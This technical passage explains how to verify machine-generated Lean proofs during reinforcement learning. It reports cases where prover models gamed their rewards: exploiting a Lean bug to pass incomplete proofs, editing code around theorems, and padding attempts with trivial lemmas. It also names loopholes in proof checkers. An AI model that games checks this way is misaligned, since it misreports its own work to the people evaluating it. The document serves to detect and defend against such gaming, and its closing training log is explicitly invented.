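A text search for `sorry` doesn't meet the second requirement, because a proof can depend on `sorry` without containing the word. Lean's `#print axioms` command is more reliable, since it lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only Lean's three standard axioms: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets Lean treat equivalent objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice). If the proof still relies on `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

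Some proofs rely on compiled code to do a calculation. This is fast, but the kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the proof depends on Lean's whole compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) notes that compiler bugs have already led to "proofs" of a contradiction, and recommends banning or restricting the practice. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it relies on compiled code, but the names of those axioms changed in Lean 4.29. It is safer to permit axioms by exact name than by name pattern. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a proof-checking service, warns against using patterns because untrusted code could give a harmful axiom a matching name.

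### Tools for checking proofs

Lean's manual lists lean4checker as the next strictest tool after `#print axioms`. It reads the compiled file and runs its theorems through the kernel again, which catches code that added an unchecked theorem to Lean's records. But lean4checker relies on the compiled file being correctly formatted, and malicious code could have corrupted that format.

The strictest tool is Comparator, from the organization that develops Lean. Reservoir's *Comparator* page, in Lean's package index, describes how it works:

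1. The designer puts the original statement in a trusted file, and the model's proof goes in another.
2. Comparator compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can change on the computer, and exports the results.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and everything the statement refers to, is the same in both.
4. It compares the proof's axioms with the permitted list.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the designer wants, through nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

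The second kernel guards against bugs in the first. In late November 2026, both kernels rejected all 97 invalid test proofs in Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of 36 proof checkers, while several other checkers accepted at least one. The tests cover only flaws somebody has thought of, so using two kernels is still worthwhile.

Comparator's guarantees apply only if nobody has already compiled the model's file in the same project, because code in that file could have altered the trusted statement. A prover that edits and compiles files throughout an attempt, as h1 does, breaks this condition unless the final check runs in a clean copy of the project. SafeVerify, another tool that compares a proof with its target statement, doesn't detect code that changes files during compilation, according to its Reservoir page. The page suggests compiling in a sandbox first.

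Lean's manual reserves Comparator for high-risk cases such as competitions with large prizes. Reinforcement learning arguably belongs in that category, since it tries millions of proofs and repeats whatever earns a reward. The obstacle is time, since Axiom Math's *comparator* page describes the tool as a slower, more thorough version of the company's usual check. A training program could run a fast check on every proof and Comparator on a random sample of the accepted ones. If 2% of accepted proofs are false, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one false proof.

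Even the strictest check has limits. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, such as whether a conjecture *C* is true or false. The model could give *C* itself as the answer and prove that *C* holds if and only if *C* holds. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation calls for a person or another program to check the answer too. Proof checks also cannot establish whether the Lean statement matches what its author intended.

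### False proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B

Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make an incomplete proof look complete, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B learned to produce such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three such proofs among the model's claimed solutions, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Ren and colleagues trained the model mainly on a 0/1 reward, so a model can learn this kind of trick without partial credit.

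In May 2025, Jason Rute pointed out on a Lean forum that the bug also got past the editor, an ordinary build, and lean4checker. Lean hadn't recorded the false theorem, so lean4checker had nothing to reject. A final check must therefore confirm both that a theorem with the right name exists and that the recorded theorems are valid. According to its documentation, Comparator looks for the theorem by name and checks its axioms, so it should reject a proof if the theorem is missing or depends on `sorry`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator doesn't address this bug, but that seems too pessimistic.

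Bodla and Yang found many more false proofs when they compared independent attempts with their tree search on 659 PutnamBench problems. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled and passed the usual search for `sorry`:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
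| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Without the audit, quadrupling the number of independent attempts seemed to solve five more problems. The audited total rose by only one.

Bodla and Yang attribute the false proofs to the model's existing tendency to produce them, not to the search. When a model has this tendency, they explain, a search can find more false proofs as well as more valid ones. The audit results fit this explanation. With 128 attempts, the audit removed 43% of the search's solutions and 44% of those from independent attempts.

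Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The audit suggests this isn't inevitable, since it found no such proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a version of Kimina-Prover, and none from the DeepSeek model on three other test sets. But the audit ran in Lean 4.15.0, which still had the bug, and it placed the `#print axioms` command in the same file as the model's proof, so it could miss a proof that interfered with Lean itself.

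### A sudden rise in LongCat-Flash-Prover's pass rate

The developers of LongCat-Flash-Prover caught a similar problem during training, when the share of accepted proofs surged around step 80. Their reward program checked that the file compiled and that the theorem's statement was unchanged, but it let the model edit the code around the theorem. They wrote a stricter check that inspects the structure of the whole file, then resumed training from step 80. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* compares models from the two runs on 1,024 training theorems:

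| Checks applied | Original reward, step 100 | Corrected reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Statement is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| File also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The first model looks far better by the original standard, but it validly proved little more than half as many theorems as the second. The corrected reward didn't remove the problem completely, since the stricter check still rejected 203 of the second model's 702 apparent proofs. Training had resumed after the surge had begun, so the model may have kept some of that behavior. Resuming from an earlier point might have worked better.

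The surge made this case easy to notice. If a trick spread slowly, the rising pass rate would look like ordinary progress, and only a stricter check on a sample of proofs would reveal the trick.

### Final checks and auxiliary rewards

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe at least six Lean systems in which a model exploited its reward. Three cases concern the final check and three concern an auxiliary reward:

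| System | What the model exploited | Part of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | A bug in Lean | Final check |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover | Freedom to edit code around the theorem | Final check |
| Prover in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* | A weak learned predictor of Lean's verdict | Final check |
| CompassPlay | A reward for resembling a reference proof | Auxiliary, for the proposer |
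| SGS without its quality score | A reward for problems that are hard to solve | Auxiliary, for the proposer |
| REAP | A cost that counted every search action equally | Auxiliary, for the prover |

Tan's Dafny model, whose programs shrank to almost nothing, may be another case.

None of the three auxiliary cases involves a prover that collected credit for failed proofs. Few provers have had a reward that gives such credit, and this kind of gaming is also harder to establish. An audit can show that a proof is false, but it can't expose twelve trivial lemmas that way, because they are all true and pass every check.

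### How to catch a gamed auxiliary reward

The first precaution is to log each part of the reward separately. Li and colleagues explain that simply merging Goedel-Code-Prover's plan score with a 0/1 reward for proving lemmas lets the plan score dominate, and the model stops getting better at finishing proofs. The total reward could still rise steadily. They avoided this imbalance by training planning and proving with separate objectives.

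The designer then needs a measure that the auxiliary reward can't affect, such as the pass rate under a strict final check on theorems kept out of training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the sign of reward hacking as rising reward with falling correctness, and derives limits on how well anyone can detect it from the training reward alone. With an auxiliary reward, a flat pass rate is already a warning if the auxiliary reward keeps rising.

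Flat results don't prove that the model is gaming the reward, though. Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model also had flat results for a long time before it suddenly succeeded.

The test conditions also have to stay the same. Bodla and Yang cite measurements in which one Goedel model solved 90% of miniF2F with an older version of Lean's library and 80% with a newer one. If a designer updates Lean during training to fix a bug, they need to retest earlier checkpoints under the new version.

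Reading the failed attempts that earned the most credit can show whether the model is making progress. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) similarly read the practice problems that SGS generated, repeatedly checking them during a long trial run. When they found flaws, they told the language model that scores quality to mark such problems down. When they later removed this quality score, the share of problems whose conclusions joined several claims with "or" rose to over 80%, and the conclusions became much longer. These problems still met the difficulty requirement, so the difficulty reward alone wouldn't have revealed the flaw.

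To find out whether the auxiliary reward caused a problem, the designer has to train again without it. One pair of runs isn't enough, because two runs with the same reward can end a few points apart by chance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a good example to follow from outside theorem proving, compares training on a flawed reward with training on an exact one. One flawed reward did worse in every repeated run, significantly so in most of them in the statistical sense. Before any training, the experiment also measured how far each flawed reward departed from the truth on constructed test cases. A designer could do the same for lemma credit by scoring a batch of trivial lemmas by hand.

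Finally, the designer should compare pass@1 with pass@k. A model can keep proving theorems that were already easy for it but stop proving hard ones, which lowers pass@k much more than pass@1. But He and colleagues found that training on the outcome reward can also lower pass@k at large k, so the comparison should include runs without the auxiliary reward.

### An invented training log

The numbers in this example are invented. A prover earns 1 for an accepted proof and 0.1 for each proved lemma, up to 0.5, even if its proof of the theorem fails. The table shows average rewards during training and audited results on 500 separate theorems:

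| Step | Total reward | From proofs | From lemmas | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 18% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 22% | 45% |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 22% | 44% |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 22% | 41% |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 22% | 38% |

The total reward rises throughout, and a designer who logged nothing else would probably continue the run. The progress is real until step 100, but after that the whole increase in reward comes from lemmas, while pass@1 stays flat and pass@32 falls.

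The designer reads the 50 failed attempts from step 400 that earned the most lemma credit. In 43 of them, the model proves five facts like 2 + 2 = 4 and then stops. At step 100, most of the lemmas were relevant to the theorem. The model still proves easy theorems, which keeps pass@1 steady, but it no longer seriously attempts the theorems it used to prove only occasionally.

Pass@32 might have fallen without the lemma credit, so the designer trains three models with it and three without, each from a different random seed:

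| Reward | Pass@1 after 400 steps | Pass@32 after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With lemma credit | 21%, 22%, 23% | 37%, 38%, 40% |
| Without lemma credit | 22%, 23%, 24% | 44%, 46%, 47% |

The pass@1 results overlap, so they don't show that the credit affected single attempts. On pass@32, the worst run without the credit beats the best run with it by four points. With only three runs of each kind, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the designer has good reason to drop the credit, or to end it at step 100 and test that version the same way.
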